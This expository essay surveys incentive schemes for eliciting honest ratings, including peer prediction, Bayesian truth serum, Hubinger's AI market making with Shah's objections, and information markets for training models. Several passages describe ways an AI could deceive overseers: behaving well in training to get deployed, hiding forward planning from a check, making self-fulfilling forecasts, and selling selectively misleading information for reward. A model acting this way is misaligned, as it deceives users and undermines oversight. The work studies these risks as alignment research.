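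Under peer prediction, raters report only "sound" or "flawed". The employer converts each report into a forecast of the chance that a randomly chosen second rater says "flawed" (22% for "sound", 38% for "flawed"), then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. An honest report produces the forecast the rater believes, so a rater does best by reporting honestly as long as the other raters do too.

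The incentive can be very weak. In the same example, if the employer pays $1 minus the quadratic loss, an honest, careful rater earns 81.3 cents per answer on average. A rater who says "sound" every time without reading anything earns 80.6 cents. Worse, if all the raters do this, each earns 95.3 cents, which is 14 cents more than honesty pays. This is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to "flawed" would earn less. Multiplying the payments would increase both the reward for care and the reward for colluding.

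The employer must also know how common flaws are and how raters respond to what they see. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) attributes the method's rarity in practice to this requirement and to the profitable dishonest equilibria.

Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version repeatedly. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful. The setup favored fixed pay because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. In real rating work, raters would find it harder to coordinate but would also have more reason to skip the reading.

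Adding peer prediction to audits doesn't necessarily help. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares such combinations with a simpler scheme that audits at random and ignores other raters' answers. With enough audits, the simpler scheme makes honesty a rater's best choice whatever the others do. The peer prediction methods the paper covers need at least that many audits to make honesty more profitable than the alternatives.

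### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need for the employer to know the probabilities in advance. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that prove more common than raters predicted, using the score

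ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of raters call an answer flawed and the average prediction was 20%, those who said "flawed" score ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. If the average prediction for "sound" was 80%, those who said "sound" score ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13.

Raters can earn more by being honest even when they expect to be in the minority. In the earlier example, raters who see a flaw expect 38% of others to see one, while raters who see no flaw expect 22%. A rater who sees a flaw therefore expects "flawed" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction.

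This reasoning assumes that raters start with the same beliefs and interpret evidence in the same way. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ widely. The original version also needs many raters, although later ones work with two or three. If everyone gives the same answer and correctly predicts unanimity, the answers carry no information and everyone scores zero. Other dishonest equilibria, such as one where all raters swap the meanings of "sound" and "flawed", pay at least as much as honesty.

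Few people could work out their best strategy from the formula, so researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximize their reward. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly well. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when asked hypothetically and 47% when the hypothetical question came with this message, close to the 44% given when the donation was real. Such results are evidence that the message works, more than that the payment formula does. The message may also be untrue, since honesty maximizes the reward only if other participants are honest and the formula's other assumptions hold. Professional raters who do thousands of tasks would have time to discover this.

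### Letting the last rater settle the market

Another approach is to score raters against someone better informed. Lehmann describes a study by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts on ten tasks. Some participants earned more for correctly predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say. These participants were more accurate than people without an incentive, and not significantly less accurate than people scored against the true outcomes. They probably assumed that the proven forecasters would be close to the truth, and so had a reason to look for the truth themselves.

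Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a similar idea into a market that needs no separate experts:

1. Raters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts and reports a probability that the claim is true.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The final report, r, stands in for the truth.
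4. The last few raters receive a flat fee. Each earlier rater who moves the forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

If a rater moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and the final report is 80%, the rater earns about 0.17. If the final report is 30%, the rater loses about 0.26. A rater who copies the previous forecast earns zero.

The flat fee deals with a temptation to mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a first rater whose evidence points to 49% but who could plausibly have seen evidence pointing to 99%. If the second and final rater knows almost nothing, the first can report 99%, which the second will copy, and score much better for agreeing on a confident forecast. This stops working when enough raters with independent evidence report in between, because their reports outweigh the false one. The market therefore never scores a rater against someone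 only a few places later.

With enough raters in between, honest reporting is an equilibrium. Everyone repeating the same uninformative number is also an equilibrium, but every scored rater after the first then earns zero, so this kind of collusion is less attractive than under basic peer prediction. All the raters could still agree to report the opposite of what they believe, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider this very unlikely.

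The proof assumes that raters share starting beliefs, don't mind risk, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. It also leaves out the effort that rating takes. As more raters contribute, each new piece of evidence tends to move the forecast less, so careful reading may not be worth the effort for later raters. Srinivasan and colleagues say the design still needs empirical tests.

Independence is an especially doubtful assumption when raters judge a persuasive AI model, because a polished argument can mislead most of them in the same way. A rater who spots the trick can report only a probability, not the reason for it, and may expect later raters to push the forecast back. That rater would then earn more by predicting the others' mistake than by reporting the truth. Paying raters based on how their answers compare can address carelessness and dishonesty, but it doesn't supply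 knowledge that all the raters lack.

### What bonuses have bought

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an accuracy bonus on a realistic rating task at Google DeepMind. People recruited through Prolific checked sentences written by the company's Gemini model, and trained fact-checkers supplied the ground truth. Raters in the bonus group could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting 80% of them right.

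Raters working alone on the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy on the subset that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons.

The bonus gave raters a meaningful incentive to be accurate. A rater who does 14 ratings in an hour, about the average in these experiments, needs 12 correct to earn it. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about an 11% chance of doing so. Improving to 75% raises the chance to 28%, which would be worth about ten minutes' pay. Raters offered the bonus seemed to work more slowly, which suggests that they tried harder without learning much more.

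Showing raters search results and quotations from relevant web pages made a larger difference than the bonus, raising accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% without any bonus. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on these sentences was 74.1%, although the raters weren't all the same people. The bonus also didn't stop raters from trusting the AI's reasoning and verdicts when these were wrong, although earlier research had suggested that money could help.

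Recchia and colleagues also tested a bonus, in an experiment where 192 people questioned a language model before answering difficult questions. Half of them knew they could earn an extra £6, which had no significant effect on their accuracy. But the bonus depended on how well the same model did when it later imitated a participant's way of questioning, not on the participant's own answers. The model's accuracy on similar questions had to rise by at least ten percentage points, and no participant achieved this. This is weak evidence about the effect of a bonus for correct verdicts, which raters can understand and influence more directly.

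The questions in these experiments had known answers, but many ratings used in training concern values or taste, where a rater may have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up these opinions on the spot or interpret the same question differently. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

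This inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so buying more labels from similar raters wouldn't cancel it out as it would random answers. A bonus might not help either, since an inconsistent rater may be trying hard to answer a question on which they have no stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to find out whether responses reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

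## Rewarding a model for moving a forecast of the human's belief

In the self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues, a late rater's report stands in for the truth, and earlier raters earn money by moving the forecast toward it. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses a similar arrangement to train AI models. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will end up believing about a question. The other, the adversary, earns reward by moving that forecast with arguments. The predictor plays the role of a market maker, a dealer in finance who always quotes a price at which others can trade.

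### Two models and one final belief

For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and gives the probability that the human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes the argument that should move this forecast the furthest, in either direction. It can consult the predictor while choosing.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
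4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops moving or the rounds run out.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training then adjusts each model to reduce its loss, a penalty calculated for every step. Let pₜ be the forecast before an argument, pₜ₊₁ the forecast after it, and p* the human's final belief. One way to write the two losses is

predictor's loss = −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ)

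adversary's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

The predictor's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with the human's belief in place of the true outcome, so it is smallest when the forecast equals that belief. The adversary's loss is lower the further the forecast moves. No forecast follows the last argument, so the human's final belief can replace the missing forecast.

Suppose the question is whether a city should close a bridge, and the human ends up 30% sure that it should. The table shows the adversary's reward, which is its loss with the sign reversed.

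| Stage | Forecast | Predictor's loss | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 50% | 0.69 | |
| After a photograph of a cracked beam | 80% | 1.19 | 0.3 |
| After a receipt for the beam's replacement | 30% | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The adversary argues for closing the bridge and then against closing it. It has no side to defend, and the human does not have to pick a winner.

With enough training, the predictor should start at 30%, because the receipt always follows the photograph. The photograph would then no longer move the forecast, and the adversary would get no reward for presenting it. A lie that a later argument will expose shouldn't be rewarded either, because the predictor forecasts the human's final belief.

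Developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. A user can then ask a question and get the forecast without reading any arguments. Hubinger doubts that the adversary would be much use on its own, because its goal keeps changing as the predictor takes in more of its arguments.

A probability isn't very useful without an explanation, and some of the predictor's answers will be wrong, so Hubinger extends the method to open questions. The predictor assigns a probability to every answer the human might write, as a language model can, and after training it can produce complete answers. The extension also removes a restriction of debate. When Alice has said Alaska and Bob has said Bali, neither can switch to Hawaii without losing, but the adversary can bring up Hawaii whenever that would move the forecast. Hubinger expects the result to reflect every potentially convincing position, not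 just the best two, although he doesn't hold this view very strongly.

The method changes only the models' incentives. The human supplies the final belief but gets no payment that depends on it. If the human skims the arguments, the predictor does best by forecasting what someone who skims will believe.

### Why a stable price should reflect every argument

Hubinger arrived at the method by thinking about someone who can manipulate a prediction market. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the human answers yes. If a trader has an argument that will raise the probability of a yes to 80%, she can buy a share before making the argument. After she makes it, the share will be worth 80 cents on average, so she expects to gain 30 cents. If her argument would lower the probability to 20%, she can buy a share that pays if the answer is no and expect the same profit. Her expected profit per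 share is the distance between the old price and the new probability, which is also the adversary's reward.

The match is less exact for a trader with a fixed budget. At a price of 20 cents, $10 buys 50 "yes" shares or 12.5 "no" shares. The trader would then earn $5 by raising the probability ten points, but only $1.25 by lowering it ten points. The adversary would get the same reward for either movement.

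Now suppose the price settles at 30 cents. If any trader had an argument that would raise the probability to 60%, she could profit by buying before she made it. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody has such an argument, so it reflects the arguments traders could make as well as those they have made. In the same way, a stable forecast should approximate what the human would believe after hearing everything relevant, which Hubinger calls reflective equilibrium. As in debate, this inference depends on the adversary's skill, because the forecast will also be stable if the adversary can't find the argument that would move it.

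A stable belief can also be false. A commenter on the post imagined a first argument that persuades the human to give an extreme answer and ignore everything that follows, so the forecast would jump once and never move again. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than true ones even after the human has heard every reply, a weakness the method shares with debate.

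Cross-examination might help, as in debate. At later steps, the adversary could question or inspect saved copies of itself. Exposing a lie should move the forecast a lot, so the adversary would be rewarded for exposing its own lies, and the predictor would learn to disregard them from the start.

Some questions may take people far too long to settle. Another commenter asked what would happen if someone in 1690 had asked such a system whether liberal democracy is a good idea, since people are still arguing about it more than 300 years later. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor might learn to forecast a half-formed opinion. Hubinger would stop only when the forecast settles, but then training would include only questions that people can settle fairly quickly. He said the predictor's behavior on slower questions would depend on how neural networks generalize.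 He guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a model that tried to trick its users.

### Paying a liar to change your mind

Hubinger noticed that his method resembled an older idea, from Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace considers a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from a seller who has a lot of evidence but can't be trusted. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is genuine, but the seller chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer.

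Grace's solution is to pay the seller each time the buyer's answer changes within a fixed period. Suppose the seller has shown only evidence in favor of a plan, and the buyer supports it. If the full evidence would turn the buyer against the plan, the seller can earn one more payment by revealing the rest. A seller who wants to earn as much as possible therefore won't stop while the buyer has the wrong answer. The seller may still withhold evidence that wouldn't change the buyer's answer. The method doesn't require the seller to share the buyer's values, so Grace thinks it could also work for questions about what someone ought to do.

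The buyer has an incentive problem too. A buyer whose mind was changed by the evidence could deny it, keep the money, and still privately know the answer. Grace would tie the buyer's official answer to an action, so a buyer who officially supports the plan when the period ends has to carry it out. When no action depends on the answer, the buyer can commit to a bet instead. Misreporting then hurts the buyer, who must act on the false report.

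Hubinger's version has no such commitment. The human doesn't pay the adversary, so they wouldn't save money by denying that they changed their mind. But they also have nothing at stake that would make an honest, careful answer worth the effort.

### Selling evidence in small pieces

According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano concluded that Grace's idea wouldn't work because the seller would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. The problem is easiest to see when the payment depends on how far a belief moves, as the adversary's reward does.

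Suppose a buyer is 50% sure of a claim and pays $1 for every percentage point that this belief moves, up or down. The seller has evidence that will settle the question. Revealing it all at once moves the belief by 50 points and earns $50. If the seller can instead divide the evidence into pieces that each move the belief by five points, with an equal chance of moving it up or down, reaching certainty takes 100 pieces on average and earns about $500. With pieces of 2.5 points, it takes 400 on average and earns about $1,000. Halving the size of the pieces doubles the expected payment, although the buyer learns nothing more.

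Hubinger's answer is that the adversary must be myopic, meaning it maximizes only the reward of its current step. Such an adversary gains nothing by saving evidence for later steps, so it should present everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction at once.

Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage. He argues that other proposals, including debate, also need some form of myopia. A debater has to plan several statements ahead, but it must not care about rewards in other debates. Otherwise it might behave well during training to get deployed, and then pursue another goal. Developers would therefore have to find out whether the model's planning stops at the end of a debate. For market making, they would only have to find out whether it plans beyond the current step at all, which he thinks is considerably easier to detect.

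The predictor has to be myopic too. A forecast can influence the belief it is about, for instance if the adversary cites it in an argument, and a predictor that took this into account might make self-fulfilling forecasts. Hubinger would use the predictor to check both models for signs of planning ahead and add a penalty to the loss of any model that showed them. Because the predictor is one of the models being checked, the check has to catch the problem before the predictor can hide it. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew whether such a check would work.

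### Adding up a long list

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that market making demands more of the human than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the human in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, with no reason to trust their source.

Shah's example is adding N numbers when the human can add only two at a time. With 1,024 numbers, a debate needs about ten rounds of halving, as in the debate about primes. In market making, the adversary can't just announce the sum of each half, because the human can't check it, so the human would have to see all 1,023 additions. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of N in debate and with N in market making. Shah compared this to the difference between PSPACE (debate) and NP (market making).

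Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's answers to other questions. For sums, the human would accept only two kinds of argument. One is that a single number sums to itself. The other is that a list sums to z because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

Suppose the predictor says that the list 3, 5, 2, 8 adds up to 20. If it also says 8 for the first half and 10 for the second, the adversary can point out that 8 + 10 = 18. The human checks this one addition and believes 18, so the forecast of 20 gets a high loss. Likewise, if the predictor said 9 for the first half, the adversary could cite the predictor's answers for the single numbers, 3 and 5. If the predictor got a single number wrong, the adversary could show that directly.

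So a predictor that leaves the adversary no profitable argument must be right about single numbers, then about pairs, and then about lists of any length. The predictor gives the right sum immediately, and the human never has to check more than one addition. Hubinger thought the argument extended to every problem a computer can settle in finite time, a class called R. That would go well beyond debate, which reaches only NEXP even with cross-examination.

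Shah objected that the human would be trusting answers that nobody had checked. Early in training most of them will be wrong, and the human will give feedback as though they were right. Suppose the predictor has learned the correct total, 18, but still outputs 9 for the first half of the list. The adversary can then add 10 for the second half and argue that the total is 19. The human believes it, and training penalizes the correct answer. On a list of 1,024 numbers, the predictor has many more chances to make such a mistake. Hubinger's proof applies in the limit of infinite training, when these mistakes have disappeared, but it doesn't show that training reaches that point.

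The predictor's answers could also support each other in a circle. In Shah's example, the adversary justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justifies "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Shah uses these short equations to stand for ones so long that a person could check the rearrangement but not the result. In a debate, an opponent can point out a circle that fits in the transcript, and penalizing debaters for continuing deals with longer circles.

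Sums avoid this problem because every argument refers to a shorter list. Hubinger believed the human could, in theory, insist on a similar ordering for any problem a computer can solve. Shah thought people wouldn't manage this in practice, any more than they could write down a perfect reward. Another commenter suggested that people might naturally find arguments from simpler cases more convincing, so correct answers would spread from short lists to long ones, but conceded that outside mathematics it may be unclear which case is simpler. Shah also thought circular arguments might not matter, since most true claims have many possible justifications, which are unlikely to all fail in the same way. He and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments.

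### Coins that keep the forecast moving

Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth. Suppose 1,000 coins lie on a table and 520 show heads. Both models can see all of them, but the human can look at only one coin per argument, and there is time for only ten arguments. The human counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads.

After ten coins, the human's estimate must lie between 495 and 505, so a perfect predictor should forecast about 500, even though it has enough information to work out that the answer is 520. If the adversary picks coins at random, the predictor can't tell in advance whether each one will raise or lower the estimate. Every coin moves the forecast by about half a head, so the adversary gets a steady reward and the forecast never settles.

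The method has a problem even when the human has time to see all the evidence. Suppose there are only ten coins. If the adversary always reveals every coin, the predictor will learn to give the right number immediately. Nothing the adversary shows can then move the forecast, so its reward is zero. It would do better to choose at random, at each step, whether to reveal a coin or stay silent. The predictor couldn't tell how many coins the human would end up seeing, so each new coin would again move its forecast. Shah concluded that the truthful outcome is not the equivalent of an equilibrium (the adversary's objective doesn't define a proper game, so the term doesn't strictly apply). The method trains the adversary to consider one step at a time, but each argument it makes changes the situation it faces at the next step.

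Hubinger replied that such an adversary wouldn't be myopic in his sense, because silence benefits it only if the predictor has learned to expect occasional silence. A myopic adversary would treat the predictor as fixed and choose an argument only for its effect on the current forecast. Shah asked how anyone would train a model to reason that way. Hubinger suggested starting with a standard method that doesn't reward looking further ahead, but agreed that this wouldn't guarantee such reasoning without an additional constraint, such as the checks for planning. Shah thought the method would fail at this point. He expected training to miss the truth even with unlimited data, whereas he thought one could prove that self-play in debate reaches an equilibrium, because debate is zero-sum.

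Hubinger's definition rules out deliberate randomizing, but it doesn't give the adversary a reason to keep revealing coins. Once the predictor always gives the right number, the adversary gets zero reward whether it argues or stays silent. If it gradually stops revealing coins, the human's final estimate becomes a guess, and training starts to move the predictor away from the right number.

A misleading argument could also unsettle a correct forecast. Suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000, and the adversary says that it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the total must be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest. If this sways the human even slightly, the adversary gains by saying it. Shah pointed out that if some argument of this kind can be made against every answer, true or false, no single forecast is stable. Hubinger expected a later argument to correct the human's belief,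 so an adversary facing a well-trained predictor would gain nothing by misleading the human. Shah replied that this works only if the correction fits in the remaining steps. Hubinger proposed citing the predictor again, this time on whether the misleading argument ought to convince the human. That would be short enough to fit, but the human would again have to trust the predictor.

### Language models in the two roles

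Holmes (2024) built a small version as a course project, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. The project showed that freely available language models could play both parts, but it didn't include the reinforcement learning that would train them.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on 16 models from three families. Each model played both roles. As market maker, it answered a question, explained its reasoning, and gave a prediction from 0 to 1. As trader, it then wrote an argument meant to shift that prediction as much as possible. The market maker answered again after seeing all the trader's arguments so far. This continued until the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other or the market maker had answered ten times.

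The questions came from five sets with known answers. The table shows how much each family's average accuracy rose, in percentage points, from the first answer to the last.

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
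| ETHICS, commonsense (moral intuitions) | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice (fairness) | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper reports −1.0 for the GPT models on the justice questions, but the five individual results for those models average −0.3. Across all the models and question sets, accuracy rose in 58 of 80 cases and fell in 22. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on justice, and the largest loss was 3.5. The Llama gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from the largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by about one point on average.

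Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but still have errors to correct. The Qwen results roughly fit this pattern. Among the GPT models, however, the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, gained the most.

The baseline was the market maker's first answer, which took far less computation than a sequence of up to ten answers with arguments in between. Some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the answer, so a fairer test of the trader would let the same model reconsider as many times without any arguments. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though they say debate sometimes brought larger gains over its own starting point.

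The procedure involved no human and used prompts alone, without training either model. The market maker had no final human belief to forecast, so it answered the question itself and revised its answer in response to criticism. The trader tried to move the prediction because it was prompted to, not because training had rewarded it for doing so. Gho and colleagues assumed that both sides would act in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work. To settle the dispute about the coins, an experiment would have to train both models against a human, or a fixed program standing in for one, and then check whether the forecast converged on the right number.

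## Markets in which raters buy information from the model

In market making, the human's belief sets the reward, but the human has nothing at stake. In an information market, buyers have decisions to make and pay for information that helps them. Suppose a city engineer must decide whether to keep a bridge open, and a consultant offers to sell her a report on it for $500. The report may be worth far more than that if it would change her decision, or nothing if it repeats what she knows. She can't tell which without reading it, and once she has read it, she doesn't need to pay.

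Economists trace this inspection paradox to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can return a car after a test drive but can't unlearn information after inspecting it. Sellers can show a title or a summary instead, but buyers then still know less than sellers about the quality of the information. The same information asymmetry drives good cars out of the used-car market.

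Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only partly, because a patent makes the invention public, and a seller who relies on an agreement has to detect a breach and prove it in court. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research on 1,600 start-ups which found that many never reach a deal with an investor, possibly because founders fear imitation. In the paper's model, an investor who has seen an invention can use it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing. If an invention is worth $100,000 with an investor's help and $40,000 without it, the inventor settles for $40,000.

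### A buyer that can forget

The paradox would disappear if the engineer could read the report and then forget it unless she paid. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases the memory. A spy wants to sell a list of names to a foreign intelligence service. The service pays through an intermediary and reads the list. If the list is good, the spy keeps the money. Otherwise, the officers who read it take the pill and the service gets its money back. The service can also make the spy take the pill, so that nobody else can buy the same list.

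Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun point out that this assumption fits people better than software. A language model that reads a new document retains nothing from it once the session ends, unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. The engineer can therefore give a copy of a model her problem and the sealed report, let it answer only "buy" or "don't buy", and delete the session. If the answer is "buy", she pays and receives the report; otherwise she never sees it. In this kind of market, inspection means reading information before deciding whether to pay for it, then forgetting it if it isn't bought.

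Stephenson and colleagues let the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent to negotiate in this way. In the example above, a deal creates an extra $60,000. If the agents split it equally, the investor pays $70,000 for an invention worth $100,000, and each side is $30,000 better off than without a deal. Because the agents may make mistakes, the investor caps what its agent can spend, and the inventor's agent can refuse a payment that is too low.

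### The Information Bazaar

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market of this kind, the Information Bazaar. A buyer agent works for someone with a question and a budget, and vendor agents sell passages from documents:

1. The buyer agent posts a tender, which states the question and the most it can spend.
2. Vendor agents search their documents and reply with quotes. Each quote contains a full passage and its price.
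3. The buyer agent inspects the quotes, pays for the passages it wants, and erases the rest.
4. It drafts an answer from what it has bought. If something is missing, it posts follow-up questions, which go through the same steps.
5. When it reaches a set depth, runs out of money or has nothing more to ask, it works the follow-up answers into the original one.

The passages came from 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. Prices, in play money, depended on how often the paper's first author had been cited. They averaged about $10 and went up to $100. A language model wrote questions that particular passages could answer, and the researchers kept the best 110. They called each question's source passage its gold passage.

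In a test of inspection, three models of the time chose among the gold passage and two alternatives after seeing either the full passages or only the titles of the papers and sections. The table shows how inspection changed their purchases, in percentage points.

| What the model bought | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +18.34 | +17.24 | +4.79 |
| The gold passage and others | −13.06 | +1.38 | +3.83 |
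| Only other passages | −6.65 | −14.75 | −3.45 |
| Nothing | +3.63 | −6.90 | −6.71 |

Inspection helped Llama 2 and GPT-4 in different ways, although their results in the first row are similar. Adding the first two rows gives the change in how often each model bought the gold passage, which was about 5 points for Llama 2 and 19 for GPT-4. Llama 2 improved mostly by no longer buying extra passages alongside the gold one, while GPT-4 improved by finding gold passages it would otherwise have missed. Small differences are unreliable, because each column should sum to zero but the sums are off by as much as three points.

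These models sometimes made poor purchases. GPT-3.5 often bought both passages when it was offered two rewordings of the same text at the same price. It did better when the prompt told it to write out an argument between two colleagues, one who wanted the best information and one who hated wasting money. Llama 2 was less likely to buy the gold passage when its price was very low, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality. The order of the options also influenced all three models.

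In tests of the whole market, with Llama 2 as the buyer, answers improved as the budget rose from $10 to $200. Inspection also led to better answers for the same spending, and without it, quality stopped improving after the buyer had spent about $50. GPT-4 judged these answers, and two people who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

The Bazaar tested only the buyer's side of the market. Vendors looked up existing text and sold it at fixed prices, and none of them learned from their sales. The experiment shows that a forgetful agent could make fairly sensible purchases, but not that selling information would teach a model to be informative.

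Rahaman and colleagues also offered a proof that inspection can't make a buyer worse off. The proof assumed that reading a passage never makes it less desirable, but a main reason to inspect a promising passage is to find out whether it is useless. They published the work later in 2024 as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have since corrected the result. In their version, a buyer who updates beliefs by the rules of probability expects to decide at least as well, on average, with a piece of information as without it. Since the buyer can always decline to pay, it also expects to lose nothing by inspecting for free.

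### Sales as training rewards

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir proposed using such a market to train models in the post *Reinforcement Learning from Market Feedback, and other uses of information markets*. The buyers are raters with problems to solve, and the seller, called the informer, is the model in training. The informer reads a rater's goal and responds with information, a price for it, and a bid for the rater's attention. Training rewards the informer for gains in its wealth and penalizes it for losses. Pallavi Sudhir presents this as a generalized form of debate that also gives raters proper incentives.

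The rater considers the offer with the highest bid, if that bid is more than the cost of considering an offer. The informer pays the bid even if it doesn't make a sale. The rater then hires a contractor, a fresh copy of a language model, to inspect the information and decide whether to buy it.

Suppose the informer bids 1 for the rater's attention and charges 6 for its information. The information helps the rater make a better decision, which raises the payoff from the task from 10 to 18.

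| | Rater | Informer |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for attention | +1 | −1 |
| Price of the information | −6 | +6 |
| Better decision | +8 | 0 |
| Total | +3 | +5 |

If the contractor declines, only the first row applies, so the informer loses 1 and the rater gains 1, less the cost of considering the offer. The bid discourages junk offers because, at these prices, an informer loses money on average unless the contractor buys more than one offer in six.

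The highest bidder doesn't always make the most useful offer, though. Suppose one informer has information worth 8 to the rater and charges 2, while another has information worth 7.5 and charges 7. If both are sure of a sale, the first can bid up to 2 and the second up to 7. The second can win the rater's attention by bidding slightly more than 2, leaving the rater with a gain of about 2.5 instead of at least 6.

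In commerce, making the contractor forget information it declines to buy protects the seller's trade secrets. A model has no trade secret to protect, so in training the forgetting instead prevents useful offers from being discouraged. Without it, the contractor could decline to buy and still pass on what it had read, and a rater could use good information while the informer lost its bid.

But the informer can also profit from misleading information. If the contractor buys such information and the payoff falls from 10 to 7, the rater loses 8 (3 from the worse decision, plus the price, minus the bid). The informer still gains 5, just as it did for good information, because its reward depends on what the contractor thinks of the information, much as reward in RLHF depends on what a rater thinks of an answer. The market improves on RLHF only if the contractor is harder to fool than the RLHF rater,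 so Pallavi Sudhir lets the contractor buy information too.

### What one inspection misses

The post illustrates the need for this with a seller who tells a shopper that only 5 of 1,000 appliances failed in a randomized test. A contractor who inspects the claim may well buy it because it sounds good, but would think differently after learning that the industry average is 1 failure in 1,000, or that nobody ran the test. Inspecting a claim does not reveal everything that affects its worth.

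Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make this precise. Leaving the price aside, they define the value of a piece of information, judged after reading it, as

E[U(new choice) | information] − E[U(old choice) | information].

U is the buyer's payoff, the new choice is the best one given the information, and the old choice is the one the buyer would have made without it. E[… | information] is the average payoff the buyer expects after reading the information. By this measure, a report can be worth a lot to the engineer if it changes her plan, but it is worth nothing if it confirms the plan.

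Their example uses a forecaster paid by the logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose she gives a new drug a 10% chance of working. Learning that a trial succeeded would raise her estimate to 40%, but the trial was badly run, and anyone who knew that too would say 20%. The seller knows both facts. Under the definition, the trial's success is worth 0.31 if he reveals it alone, while the two facts together are worth 0.04. He therefore earns more by leaving out the flaw, even though he tells no lies.

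Learning only that the trial succeeded is worth −0.05 to the buyer when judged using both facts. It moves her forecast from 10% to 40% when the best available forecast is 20%, and the scoring rule penalizes 40% more than 10%, so she would be paying the seller to make her forecast worse.

### Asking the market about each purchase

Whether to buy the trial result is itself a decision, so the forecaster's agent can ask the market for help with it. Another informer might then sell the agent the fact that the trial was badly run. The agent can ask for help deciding on that purchase too.

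Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh first consider a simple way to do this, the successive inspection protocol. Each round of questions uses the Bazaar's method, and whatever the agent buys in one round helps only with the decision that prompted it. They show what can go wrong with a choice between three meals. Boiled legumes are the best, rice is less healthy, and raw legumes are toxic. The market offers free advice in two rounds:

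- To help choose a meal, informers offer "legumes are toxic" and "rice is unhealthy".
- To help choose between those two pieces of advice, an informer offers "boiling removes the toxins from legumes".

The agent can use the fact about boiling when it decides which advice to take, but no longer has it when it chooses the meal. The best it can do is accept the warning about legumes and eat rice, even though it has seen all the information it needed to choose the best meal.

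The recursive inspection protocol keeps the fact about boiling until the end:

1. The buyer posts a decision, and informers offer information about it.
2. An agent inspects the offers. Before buying anything, it posts a new question about which of them to buy.
3. Informers respond to that question, another agent inspects their offers, and so on down to a fixed depth.
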